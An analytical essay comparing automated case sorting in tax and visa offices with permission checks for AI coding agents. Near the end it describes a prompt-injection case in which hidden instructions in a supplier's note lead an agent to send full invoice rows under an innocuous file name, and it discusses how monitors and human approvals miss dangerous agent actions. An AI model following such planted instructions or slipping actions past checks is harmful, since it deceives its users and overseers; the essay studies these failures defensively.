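Auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate examined how officials handled the random cases. The state's tax offices process more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year. They used to select 3% of these at random, but reduced this to 2%, the rate in other states, starting with returns for 2018. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) reports that 293 (60%) of the 488 randomly selected assessments the auditors examined had defects. On balance, the tax offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low, or about €360 per assessment examined.

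The officials had checked the random cases no more thoroughly than any others. Taxpayers now send in few receipts, so a comprehensive review would often mean asking for evidence, but officials had taken such steps in only one case in five. They skipped even simple checks on doubtful claims, such as verifying the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace. The state tax office had told them to be comprehensive but had not explained what that meant. It replied that most of the cases dated from before a round of training and that the results were already improving.

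Bavaria had similar trouble. In 2020 its system passed 37% of 5.3 million returns without a flag. Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022) reports that state tax office inspectors criticised the work in 34% of 349 random cases. In a separate check of deductions for maintenance payments, the auditors found fault with 16 of 20. They concluded that attempts to raise officials' awareness of the problem had failed, and that the state was not doing the evaluation required by law.

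The auditors recommended looking at North Rhine-Westphalia, where some tax offices give the randomly selected cases to special quality teams. Bavaria's finance ministry considered the idea but rejected it, saying there was no evidence from across the states that such teams improved the work. The auditors pointed out that only one state had them, so such evidence could hardly exist. In November 2024 the ministry reported more training and a conference session on the subject. The auditors now consider their concerns largely met (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*, 2025). The follow-up gives no new error rate, so it is unclear whether the checking itself has improved.

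The auditors may also have chosen offices or cases where they expected problems, so 60% and 34% are not reliable estimates for Germany as a whole. But a legal duty to check returns at random evidently doesn't guarantee that the checks are thorough. An official with many returns to process has little reason to spend an hour on one that looks fine.

### How many checks are enough

If approvals are wrong at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, an office needs enough clean checks to bring this chance down to 5%:

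$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 checks without a mistake, which would take ACC 46 weeks at 650 checks a week. ACC did more than 30,000 checks but found 7 mistakes, so its best estimate of the error rate is about 2 in 10,000.

The number of checks matters far more than the percentage sampled. A 2% sample in Rhineland-Palatinate gives about 26,000 checks a year. In a single office with 5,000 returns, it gives 100 checks, and finding no errors in those 100 rules out only error rates above 3%.

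The calculation assumes that checkers notice every mistake. If they notice only a share *h* of them, the number of clean checks needed rises to about 3/(*hp*). With *h* at 50%, the office needs 60,000 clean checks, and with *h* at 15%, it needs 200,000. An office that finds no errors can't tell whether its software is good or its checkers are careless unless it measures *h*, which it can do by planting cases with known mistakes among the ones its staff check. Anthropic's study did something similar when it swapped one harmless prompt for a dangerous command.

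An office can also find more mistakes with the same effort by checking some approvals more often than others. In ACC's pre-launch test, diagnoses between the 70% and 90% marks made up 22% of acceptances but 68% of later declines. A sensible sample would include more claims from that band and correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall rate. It should still include some of the claims with the best scores, because mistakes the model makes with complete confidence would show up only there.

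Unlike the reviews in the first formula, these checks are for estimating *p*, which the office needs to decide where to set the boundary for all the other cases. Checking a single ordinary approval is almost never worthwhile in itself, since the approval is almost certainly fine, but the office can estimate *p* by checking a sample.

### Rules written by tired users

Claude Code users can change which commands need their approval. They can turn off future prompts for a command when one appears, or write a rule in a settings file. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule of their own that allows shell commands, which are typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

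Many of these rules are extremely broad. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for users whose rules allow any shell command and another 43% for users whose rules allow an interpreter (a program that runs code), but it does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did.

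An interpreter rule can look narrow while allowing nearly everything. Suppose a developer is tired of approving the same test command, which starts with "python", and writes a rule that allows every command starting with "python". The tests now run without interruption, but so does any other Python program, including one that deletes the project or sends a customer list to a stranger.

Some users go further and turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely before the company adopted auto mode.

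ACC's managers and these users had much the same motive. Too many cases were reaching people, and nearly all of them were fine. But they used very different methods to reduce the number.

| | ACC's thresholds | Users' own permission rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about errors | Pre-launch tests and weekly checks | Usually only the user's impression that nothing has gone wrong |
| Size of each step | Claims with slightly lower scores | Often any program at all |
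| Warning sign | 30 false approvals in 20,000 checks | None, unless the user notices damage |
| Way back | ACC raised the threshold again after the lockdown | The rule stays in the settings until someone removes it |

The size of each expansion matters most. ACC could accept a few more claims and check the results before going further. A rule for "python" doesn't score commands, so the user can't approve only the safest tenth of them. A user's impression that nothing has gone wrong is also weak evidence. After 300 harmless commands, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as 1%.

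The very broad rules that auto mode suspends stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If a user leaves auto mode to send code to an outside destination, and the command matches one of these rules, it can run without a prompt.

### Checking what an agent has already done

Anthropic reviewed approved actions in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

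The comparison favours auto mode, although people who choose to approve by hand may also do different work. But the study covers only flagged sessions, a weakness that Germany's random selection is meant to avoid, so neither percentage is an error rate for ordinary sessions. It also misses any harm that the safety systems failed to flag. An agent that copies the wrong address into a batch of invoices, for example, might leave nothing for a safety system to find, whereas a deleted database is easy to notice.

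Other published numbers measure different things. Gusto's figure, that about 10% of sessions had at least one block, covers what the check stopped. Apollo Research's miss rates come from artificial attacks. OpenAI's snapshot gives the number of actions its reviewer approved, but not how many of those it should have refused. Neither Gusto nor OpenAI appears to have published an equivalent of ACC's weekly check, in which people would examine a random selection of approved actions and report how many were wrong.

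Such a check would be harder to run for agents than for injury claims. A claim fits on a form, but a reviewer can understand a command only by also looking at the request, the project and the earlier steps. Mistakes also cluster, because one misunderstanding can cause many errors in the same session. Thirty actions from one session therefore provide much less information than thirty from different sessions, and it would be better to sample whole sessions. If reading one takes 20 minutes, reading 30,000 takes 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work. A large developer could afford that, but a company with a dozen programmers could not, and it would also have too few sessions.

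A model could do most of the reading, as one did in Anthropic's study, while people examine a random sample of what it passed. They would have to be strict about this check, because a model that grades another model may overlook the same problems, much as ACC's checkers may share the assumptions of the staff whose decisions trained the software.

The sample would also go out of date quickly. ACC adjusted its thresholds several times in two years but made few changes to the models behind them, so it could combine results from its checks over time. Anthropic, by contrast, changed auto mode's rules and the information it receives within months of publishing the March error rates. A developer would therefore have to collect a large sample within weeks and start again after each major change.

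## Pre-filtering bias: what sorting does to the cases people see

Random checks test the cases that software approves. Sorting also affects the cases it leaves for people, and it does so through four mechanisms that are easy to confuse:

- **Composition:** officers see a larger share of bad cases because the software has taken away so many good ones.
- **Signal:** an officer who knows that the software did not approve a case may hold that against it.
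- **Queue:** applicants whose cases go to an officer wait longer than the rest.
- **Learning:** the office records different things about approved and referred cases, so an update of the software can carry old mistakes into the new version.

Only the signal distorts an officer's judgement of the case at hand, but from outside, the other three can look much the same.

### Composition: more refusals from the same officers

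Suppose 10,000 applications arrive, 4% of them deserve refusal, and software approves 90% with almost no errors. Officers receive the remaining 1,000, which include nearly all of the 400 bad ones. So about 40% of the cases they see deserve refusal, compared with 4% of all applications. These illustrative numbers resemble those from ACC's early years, when staff had been declining about 4% of claims and the software was meant to accept 90%.

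More generally, let *b* be the share of all cases that deserve refusal, *a* the share the software approves, and *e* the share of those approvals that are wrong. The share of referred cases that deserve refusal is then

$$\frac{b - ae}{1 - a}$$

If the office raises *a* from 90% to 95% and *e* stays near zero, the share of bad applications in the pile left for people doubles to 80%, because the software removes another 500 good applications and leaves the same 400 bad ones.

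An office therefore can't tell from a 40% refusal rate on referred cases whether sorting has biased its officers. They might be refusing 400 of 1,000 cases when only 350 deserve it. To find out, the office has to compare how officers decide similar cases with and without the sorting.

The same calculation gives a different result for AI agents. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, only about 1 in 6 of the actions auto mode stops is dangerous, as calculated earlier from its March 2026 error rates (0.4% false blocks and 17% misses).

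This is an illustration too, and the result depends heavily on the assumed base rate:

| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Dangerous actions among those stopped |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |

In the middle row, sorting raises the share of dangerous actions about 170-fold, compared with tenfold in the public office. Most stopped actions are still harmless because dangerous ones were so rare before sorting. So an officer reviewing a referred case should start with quite different expectations from a developer reviewing a blocked command.

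### Signal: what a referral suggests to an officer

A referral is evidence, so it is reasonable for an officer to consider it. In the example above, someone who knows only that the software referred a case would be right to give it a 40% chance of deserving refusal. But an officer who then reads the file can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software referred an applicant because she has never travelled abroad and has only just started her job. The officer reads the same two facts and marks her down for them, although the 40% already takes them into account.

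This double counting can have a large effect. The facts in the file moved the odds of a deserved refusal from 4:96 to 40:60, a factor of 16. An officer who starts at 40:60 and applies the same factor again gets odds of almost 11 to 1, a 91% chance that the applicant deserves refusal. Few people would count everything twice, but even partial double counting makes officers too harsh.

In 2015 Britain's Home Office began introducing the Streaming Tool, a program that gave visa officers an explicit signal about each application. It used a series of yes/no questions to rate the application green, amber or red, for low, medium or high risk. The tool drew on data about past abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. It approved nothing by itself, so officers decided every application with the rating in front of them.

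*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), by the government's independent inspector of borders, reports the results for visitor visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017 and how many decisions managers expected from an officer each day.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Expected decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
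| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. The whole difference could come from the applications themselves, since a good tool would rate the weak ones red. Officers also approved nearly half of the red applications, so they weren't simply obeying the rating. Among applications to settle in Britain, they refused a smaller share of reds (28%) than ambers (37.5%), although the number of applications may have been small.

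The working conditions are better evidence for the inspectors' worries. At 75 decisions a day, an officer has about six minutes for each. In Istanbul, the daily average peaked at 137 decisions per officer in November 2016, or just over three minutes each. Managers had to review refusals of green applications and approvals of red ones, but they reviewed decisions that agreed with the rating only as part of general quality checks. An officer who agreed with the rating therefore saved a manager some work. In Croydon, more than 3,600 decisions went against the rating in those two months, about 3,100 of them approvals of red applications, and the office had five managers to review them.

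Managers told the inspectors that the rating was only an indicator, but they appeared to use it to defend decisions the inspectors disputed. Bolt warned that the tool might in practice start to determine the decisions, especially for green applications, where officers had the least time and nobody had to review an approval. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, can therefore help applicants as well as hurt them.

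The Home Office may have missed a chance to measure the effect. Staff in Croydon recalled that temporarily deleting a single question had turned some green applications amber. If officers refused those applications more often than similar ones from the week before, the colour alone was probably the cause. The inspection report mentions only the extra work this created.

In early 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove took the Home Office to court over the tool. They argued that its use of nationality was unlawful race discrimination and that its feedback loops could produce further discrimination. The Home Office responded by suspending the tool in August 2020, so the court did not rule on either argument.

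### A softer label

The replacement sorts applications by complexity instead of risk. Complex applications go directly to senior officials. Simple ones go to junior officials, who can approve them or pass them to a more senior colleague. This closely resembles the approval-only rule, but applies to people instead of an automated system. Nationality is again used in sorting, though more narrowly and with a minister's authorisation. Applications that match any of 41 risk profiles, which together include 21 nationalities, go to senior officials.

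Bolt's successor, Neal, was fairly positive about the new system in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023), which followed visits in the winter of 2022–23. His inspectors examined 100 applications and found that the system had sent 96 to the right place. They were satisfied that the sorting had not influenced the decision in 81 of the 100. In the other 19, the official had noted taking the sorting into account. Staff said this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it needed a record that an official of the right grade had made the decision.

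The 81% is only weak evidence, because an official who is unconsciously swayed by a label won't mention it in the notes. But the new label, "complex", is probably an improvement, because it gives officials a reason to read a file carefully, while "high risk" is closer to a reason to refuse it. One manager recalled that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue".

Staff had also begun to judge risk in their own ways. Some junior officials had learned which features the risk profiles contained and passed on applications that matched several of them. One office ignored the "simple" label on applications from certain visa centres. In another case, officials had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and the inspectors could find no clear legal basis for this. Even if a department removes a rating from the screen, people who handle thousands of applications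 will still form their own idea of which ones are suspicious.

The junior officials, however, had to decide 40 to 50 applications a day, and an application they passed to a senior colleague did not count towards this target. An official who was behind late in the day therefore had a reason to approve a doubtful application rather than pass it on.

### Keeping the result from the officer

Canada tries to keep the sorting from influencing officers, partly by telling them less. According to IRCC's impact assessment of the visitor visa system, which Das and colleagues examined, officers don't learn the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis. For another group of tools, which use only rules written by staff, IRCC (2023) relies on training officers not to let the sorting influence them. IRCC adds in its February 2026 briefing note that officers learn in training that a lack of automatic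 approval doesn't mean they should refuse.

IRCC has a reasonable argument that a referral reveals little about the applicant. Its *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023) lists ordinary reasons why the software might not approve a couple's application, none of which suggests that the marriage is fake: a missing detail, a type of birth certificate that officers rarely see, or a child whose custody someone has to check.

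However, an approval-only system can't easily hide its result from officers. When the software approves a visitor's eligibility, the officer assesses only admissibility, so an officer who has to assess both can tell that the software didn't approve the application. Keeping the rules secret may then make things worse, because the officer doesn't know whether the reason was a missing form or a suspicious bank statement.

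One remedy is to mix in cases that the software would have approved. IRCC already sends some of these to officers for a full review. Suppose an office adds 250 of them, unmarked, to the 1,000 referred cases in the earlier example. The share that deserves refusal falls from 40% to 32%, and officers can no longer be sure that the software flagged any particular file. Officers have to do 250 extra reviews, but the office needs some of those anyway to check the software.

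Canadian lawyers disagree with IRCC about how well the separation works. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that a high-risk flag makes officers more likely to look for reasons to refuse. She also pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. But she said she has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. Officers may be ignoring the flags, not seeing them, or not writing them down.

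It may also be hard to reconstruct what an officer saw. Meurrens on Immigration describes a 2021 trial in which software sorted couples' applications into a "Green Bin" or a "Standard Bin" and produced reports for officers deciding eligibility. IRCC deleted the reports after use.

### Do officials follow an algorithm's advice?

Experiments can separate the effect of advice from the effect of which cases people see, because researchers can show people the same case with different advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs using a prediction that came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Other evidence in the file contradicted the prediction.

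In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second, with 904, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who did not favour the algorithm either and did not show the stereotype effect. The researchers suspect that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

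These results are only partly reassuring. People trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert, but the results don't show that they ignored it. An officer who gives a referral the same weight as a colleague's warning may still be giving it too much weight.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight corrects a biased system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals were about equally likely to follow either system. This is a bad sign for any arrangement that relies on a person to notice unfair sorting, although the participants worked in human resources and banking rather than government.

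In *'Just like I thought'*, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that 124 Dutch police officers trusted and followed an AI recommendation more when it agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendation made no clear difference. If visa officers behave the same way, a referral will do the most harm to applicants the officer already has doubts about.

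All three teams gave people explicit advice. A referral in an approval-only system is vaguer, because it means only that the software did not approve the case. An immigration department could test the effect of such a referral by giving similar files to two groups of officers and telling only one group that the software had not approved them. Detecting a rise in refusals from 40% to 45% would take about 1,500 files in each group, a small part of a large programme's yearly work.

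### Queue: two months longer in Canada

Canada's auditors measured waiting times directly when they studied the tool that IRCC introduced in April 2021 for couples already living in Canada. The tool's stated purpose was to help everyone, because IRCC would move some of the time it saved to applications that needed an officer.

According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023), applications with an automatic eligibility decision took 7.7 months on average, and the others took 9.5. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applications from Indian and South Korean citizens received automatic eligibility decisions more often than most and moved faster than average.

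The auditors had no complaint about how IRCC had prepared. It had assessed the tool's impact, arranged a peer review and planned to check that the tool decided as an officer would. But it did not monitor whether waiting times fell for everyone. It knew that applications without automatic approval were falling behind, but it had no plan to reduce the gap and had not moved enough staff to them. It also did not track waiting times by citizenship in any of its permanent residence programmes, so it was unlikely to notice what was happening to Haitians.

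The 1.8-month gap doesn't prove that the tool made anyone wait longer than before. Harder applications take longer in any system, and the auditors acknowledged that conditions in some countries add to the delay. IRCC had not examined how much of the gap was due to complexity. But the averages cover only finished applications, so if more of the officer-reviewed ones were still waiting, as the auditors' remarks suggest, the real gap was larger.

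Canada's yearly admission targets make the problem worse because they fix the number of applications officers complete each year. Suppose a programme can complete 1,000 applications a year and receives 600 easy and 600 hard ones. If officers treat both kinds alike, they complete 500 of each, and each backlog grows by 100. If all the easy ones get through first, only 400 places remain for the hard ones, so the hard backlog grows by 200 and those applicants wait longer, even though officers work as fast as before.

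IRCC replied that its tools don't put any application on hold or give priority to routine ones, and so do not directly increase waiting times. This may be true of the software, but an application that reaches the final stage sooner can take one of the year's places sooner, and someone else then has to wait for the next.

### What IRCC has done since

In its *Responses to the OAG's Report on Permanent Residents* (2024), IRCC accepted the auditors' recommendation and agreed to monitor the two groups, but called equal waiting times "not expected nor possible" because the officer-reviewed applications tend to be more complex. IRCC aims to meet the same published service standard for both groups, which is sensible as long as it enforces the standard for the slower group.

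IRCC (2023) set itself deadlines of January 2024 for a regular report on the two groups' waiting times, April 2024 for a plan to reduce the gap if more staff could help, and April 2025 for any further measures. The combined backlog for spouses, partners and children outside Quebec had already fallen from 24% to 16% of waiting applications between January and October 2023, but this combined figure doesn't show whether the gap between the groups has narrowed.

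At a December 2023 hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, the auditors and the department gave different accounts of who benefits from automation. One auditor said that only applicants who met the tool's criteria had gained, because IRCC had not yet moved resources to the others (openparliament.ca, 2023). Christiane Fox, the department's deputy minister, said that automation helps all applicants and that "we just need to demonstrate that clearly."

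In May 2024 IRCC extended the approach with two similar tools for couples applying from overseas. *Using technology responsibly*, a page on IRCC's website, says the department will monitor all such tools for unintended effects but gives no results. The briefing note of February 2026 tells the minister to say, if pressed, that complexity will always be a key factor in waiting times. Neither document compares the two groups, so it is unclear whether the gap the auditors found still exists.

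Britain has a similar gap. Neal looked at visitor visa applications received worldwide on 1 November 2022. The Home Office decided 92% of the simple ones within its standard of 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. It decided 30% in time of the 529 that a junior official had referred to someone more senior. All applicants had paid the same standard fee.

One of the British risk profiles shows who bears the burden of this. It classed as complex all applicants of one nationality who requested a six-month visa at a certain centre, because about 6% of past visitors who fitted the description had claimed asylum, although the other 94% had not. The profile didn't ask for any particular check, and the inspectors had difficulty seeing how it would deal with the risk. The Home Office replied that a decision by a more senior official was extra scrutiny in itself, but a longer wait for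 the applicants was the more predictable result.

### Learning: the records behind the next version

As mentioned earlier for IRCC's visa software, there is a risk that a model learns from its own approvals. This risk comes from unequal records. An approved application may never get a close look, while an officer gives a referred one full attention and a decision with reasons.

A wrong refusal, by contrast, stays in the data as a correct one, because a visitor whom Canada refuses never gets the chance to show that she would have gone home after her visit. IRCC's full reviews of would-be approvals help with mistaken approvals, but IRCC runs no matching experiment in which it admits a random sample of the people its officers would refuse. It also checks that its tools' results are consistent with full human reviews, but this check, like ACC's weekly ones, can't reveal a mistake that officers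 and software share.

Unequal checking can make two identical groups look different. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications from each of two countries, and 5% of each contain a forged document. It checks 20% of the applications from country A and 60% of those from country B. If a check always reveals a forgery, the office finds 100 from A and 300 from B. If it then sets each year's checks in proportion to the forgeries it found the year before, B will keep getting three times as many checks as A.

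The office can correct this simple version of the problem by dividing the number of forgeries it finds by the number of checks. It found 100 forgeries in 2,000 checks for A and 300 in 6,000 for B, a rate of 5% for both. This works only if the office picks applications at random within each country. If officers check only the suspicious applications from A but nearly all of those from B, the rates aren't comparable.

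Britain's new system could contain a loop of this kind. A nationality can get onto the list for closer examination because many of its citizens have claimed asylum in Britain, or because officials often refuse them for giving false information. Closer examination is likely to uncover more false information, which may then help keep the nationality on the list when officials update it, about twice a year. But the extra checks also find real forgeries. In one week, the Croydon team that verifies documents identified 80 to 100, notably more than before the new system. So the Home Office has good reason to examine some applications closely, as long as it doesn't mistake the effect of closer examination for a difference between nationalities.

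Loops can also form around a single person. ACC's score uses how recently the insurer declined a claim from the same client, so one wrong refusal makes the next claim more likely to go to a member of staff. In Canada, an earlier visa approval can help an application count as simple, and someone an officer wrongly refused lacks that advantage. Under an approval-only rule, the immediate effect is a longer wait, but the loop becomes more serious if the officer also reads the referral as a warning.

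### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both signal and learning. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being incorrect, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model had learned from past applications that the authority regarded as correct or incorrect. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reports that the model used Dutch citizenship as one of its factors and gave higher risk scores to applicants without it.

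An official reviewed the applications that the model picked out but, according to Amnesty, received no information about why the score was high. The official therefore had no way to tell whether the model had found an inconsistency in the childcare hours or had reacted to a foreign passport. The authority could also stop a family's payments during an investigation, so being selected could harm a family before anyone had reached a decision.

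Amnesty argues that the self-learning design could reinforce the bias. If officials look mainly at high-scoring families, they will find most of their errors there, and those errors become examples for the next round of training. Low-scoring families also make mistakes on their forms, but officials are less likely to find them. It is hard to say how much this loop added to the bias already in the model.

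In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model was only one cause of the scandal, and for many families it was not the main one. The tax authority also demanded repayment of whole years of benefits over small errors and pursued groups of parents as suspected fraudsters. Without those policies, a wrong risk score would have caused a family some delay and worry, but the family probably would not have lost its home.

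The Dutch model selected applications to investigate, whereas ACC's software looked for claims to accept, but a person still made the final decision in the Dutch system. A rule that only people may refuse therefore gives limited protection if the same office uses software to choose whom to suspect.

### A user who sees only the stopped actions

Suppose a developer lets an agent run and looks only at the actions that its check has stopped. The composition effect certainly applies, since it is arithmetic. On the earlier assumptions, 1 in 6 of these actions is dangerous. But Claude Code calls in the user only after repeated blocks, so the developer is interrupted for only some of the stopped actions. The dangerous share of those may be lower than 1 in 6 if most repeated blocks come from missing information, but it could be much higher if they come from an agent that keeps trying to do something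 it shouldn't.

A developer who sees the word "blocked" may assume that the check had a good reason and reject a harmless command. After five false alarms, the same developer may assume that the check is wrong again and approve a sixth command that is dangerous. None of the experiments on officials shows which is more likely, because their participants did not face a long series of mostly false warnings. Anthropic's study of paid testers doesn't show it either, because it placed a dangerous command among ordinary prompts instead of showing people only what a check had stopped.

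The developer never sees the actions that the check lets through, and will probably think they were all fine. On the same assumptions, though, out of every 100,000 actions, the check lets through 17 dangerous ones and about 99,500 harmless ones. Bolt had the same worry about green visa applications, which officers approved quickly and managers did not have to review, although an officer still opened those files.

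The queue matters less for AI agents, since no group of developers is in the Haitian couples' position, at least while each developer supervises their own agent. A company could still create such a group if its check often blocks actions that use an unusual programming language, for the same reason that Canadian software refers unusual birth certificates. The few developers who use that language would then have slower agents than their colleagues.

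If an agent developer trains the next check on users' responses, that check could learn to block less, whether or not the earlier blocks were right. A user who approves a blocked action creates a record that the block was wrong, even if they clicked without reading. But a dangerous action that the check allowed is recorded as a mistake only if somebody notices the damage. Nobody has tested how strong this effect is in practice, or what effect the word "blocked" has.

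A company could study both with its own agents. It could show some users a stopped action with the check's verdict and others the same action without it, and mix in a few harmless actions that the check had allowed. Reviewing a random sample of allowed actions would also keep the next version of the check from learning only from those someone happened to question.

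## Approval fatigue: why people stop reading what they approve

People sometimes approve dangerous commands because they are tired, as the term "approval fatigue" suggests, but a well-rested person can make the same mistake for other reasons, such as not understanding the command. The remedy depends on the reason, since a break may help with tiredness but not with a lack of understanding.

### Six reasons to click "approve"

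| Reason | What happens | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Attention runs down during a session | People catch fewer dangerous commands over time, and more again after a rest |
| Habit | The click becomes automatic | People catch more as soon as the prompt looks different, even without a rest |
| Rarity | After many harmless prompts, people expect another one | People catch more when a larger share of the prompts is dangerous |
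| Trust | People assume that the agent or its developer has prevented anything bad | People catch fewer when they believe the agent is reliable |
| Lack of time | People have other work to finish | People catch more when nobody is waiting for the result |
| Lack of knowledge | People read the command but can't tell what it will do | People miss it even with unlimited time, and catch it once someone explains it |

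In research on visual search, people look for a target among other objects, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. They miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, and after finding nothing many times, they stop looking sooner. The effect may be weaker or stronger for permission prompts, which are text rather than pictures.

Several of these reasons can apply at once, and they look the same from outside. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. This is a problem for any tool that offers to stop asking about a command the user keeps approving.

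### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment so far. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

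Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
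| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053. Adding the person would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

At their overall rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they caught 6, or about 5%. Perhaps the commands that got past the model also looked acceptable to people. A reviewer's average catch rate can therefore overstate how useful the reviewer is as a backup to auto mode.

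The study has weaknesses. The testers were not risking their own code, and they may have assumed that nothing terrible could happen in a test environment. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and auto mode might have scored lower on a different set of dangerous commands.

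The experiment also measured only one kind of mistake, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100% and got no work done. To compare people and auto mode fully, the vendor would also have had to count the harmless commands each stopped.

Commenting on the results on his weblog, software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds it entirely believable that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions. He still considers the 11% it missed a problem, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting prompt injection.

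Even if developers were three times as careful with their own code as the testers were, they would catch about 41% of dangerous commands, which is still less than half of auto mode's rate.

### Even fresh reviewers missed most of them

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with the length of the session.

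The fall from 17% to 5% is approval fatigue, but it explains few of the mistakes in this study. If all the testers had kept refusing 17% of the dangerous commands, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143. They would still have approved 874 of the 910 they approved, so the decline accounts for about 4% of the misses. The decline matters more in long sessions, because after 50 prompts people miss 95 of every 100 dangerous commands, including 12 they would have caught when fresh.

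The decline could also come from habit or from learning that danger is rare, since a tester who has approved 50 harmless prompts has had time for both. The vendor might have been able to separate these causes from tiredness by giving half of the testers a break.

The group that saw 50 prompts may also have included more testers who were careless from the start, because people who click quickly get through more prompts in the same time. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, so it is hard to judge how much this mattered.

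Fresh testers may have missed the 83% because years of dismissing dialogue boxes had left them in the habit of approving without reading, or because they read the command and didn't recognise the danger. Response times would help distinguish the two, since a person who approves a long command in half a second has not read it, but Anthropic has not published them.

### When the prompt does not show the danger

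People sometimes approve a dangerous action because the approval prompt gives them no way to recognise it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The prompt shows the right recipient and an ordinary file name, so nothing in it looks wrong.

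The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
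| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Twelve decisions in about 20 minutes are unlikely to exhaust anyone, and unsafe requests were not rare, since they made up half of the total. Lack of knowledge is the most natural explanation for much of the 55%, because the rate fell to 32.5% when people got the relevant facts. It is less certain that the arrangement of the facts helped, because each group had only 20 people and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

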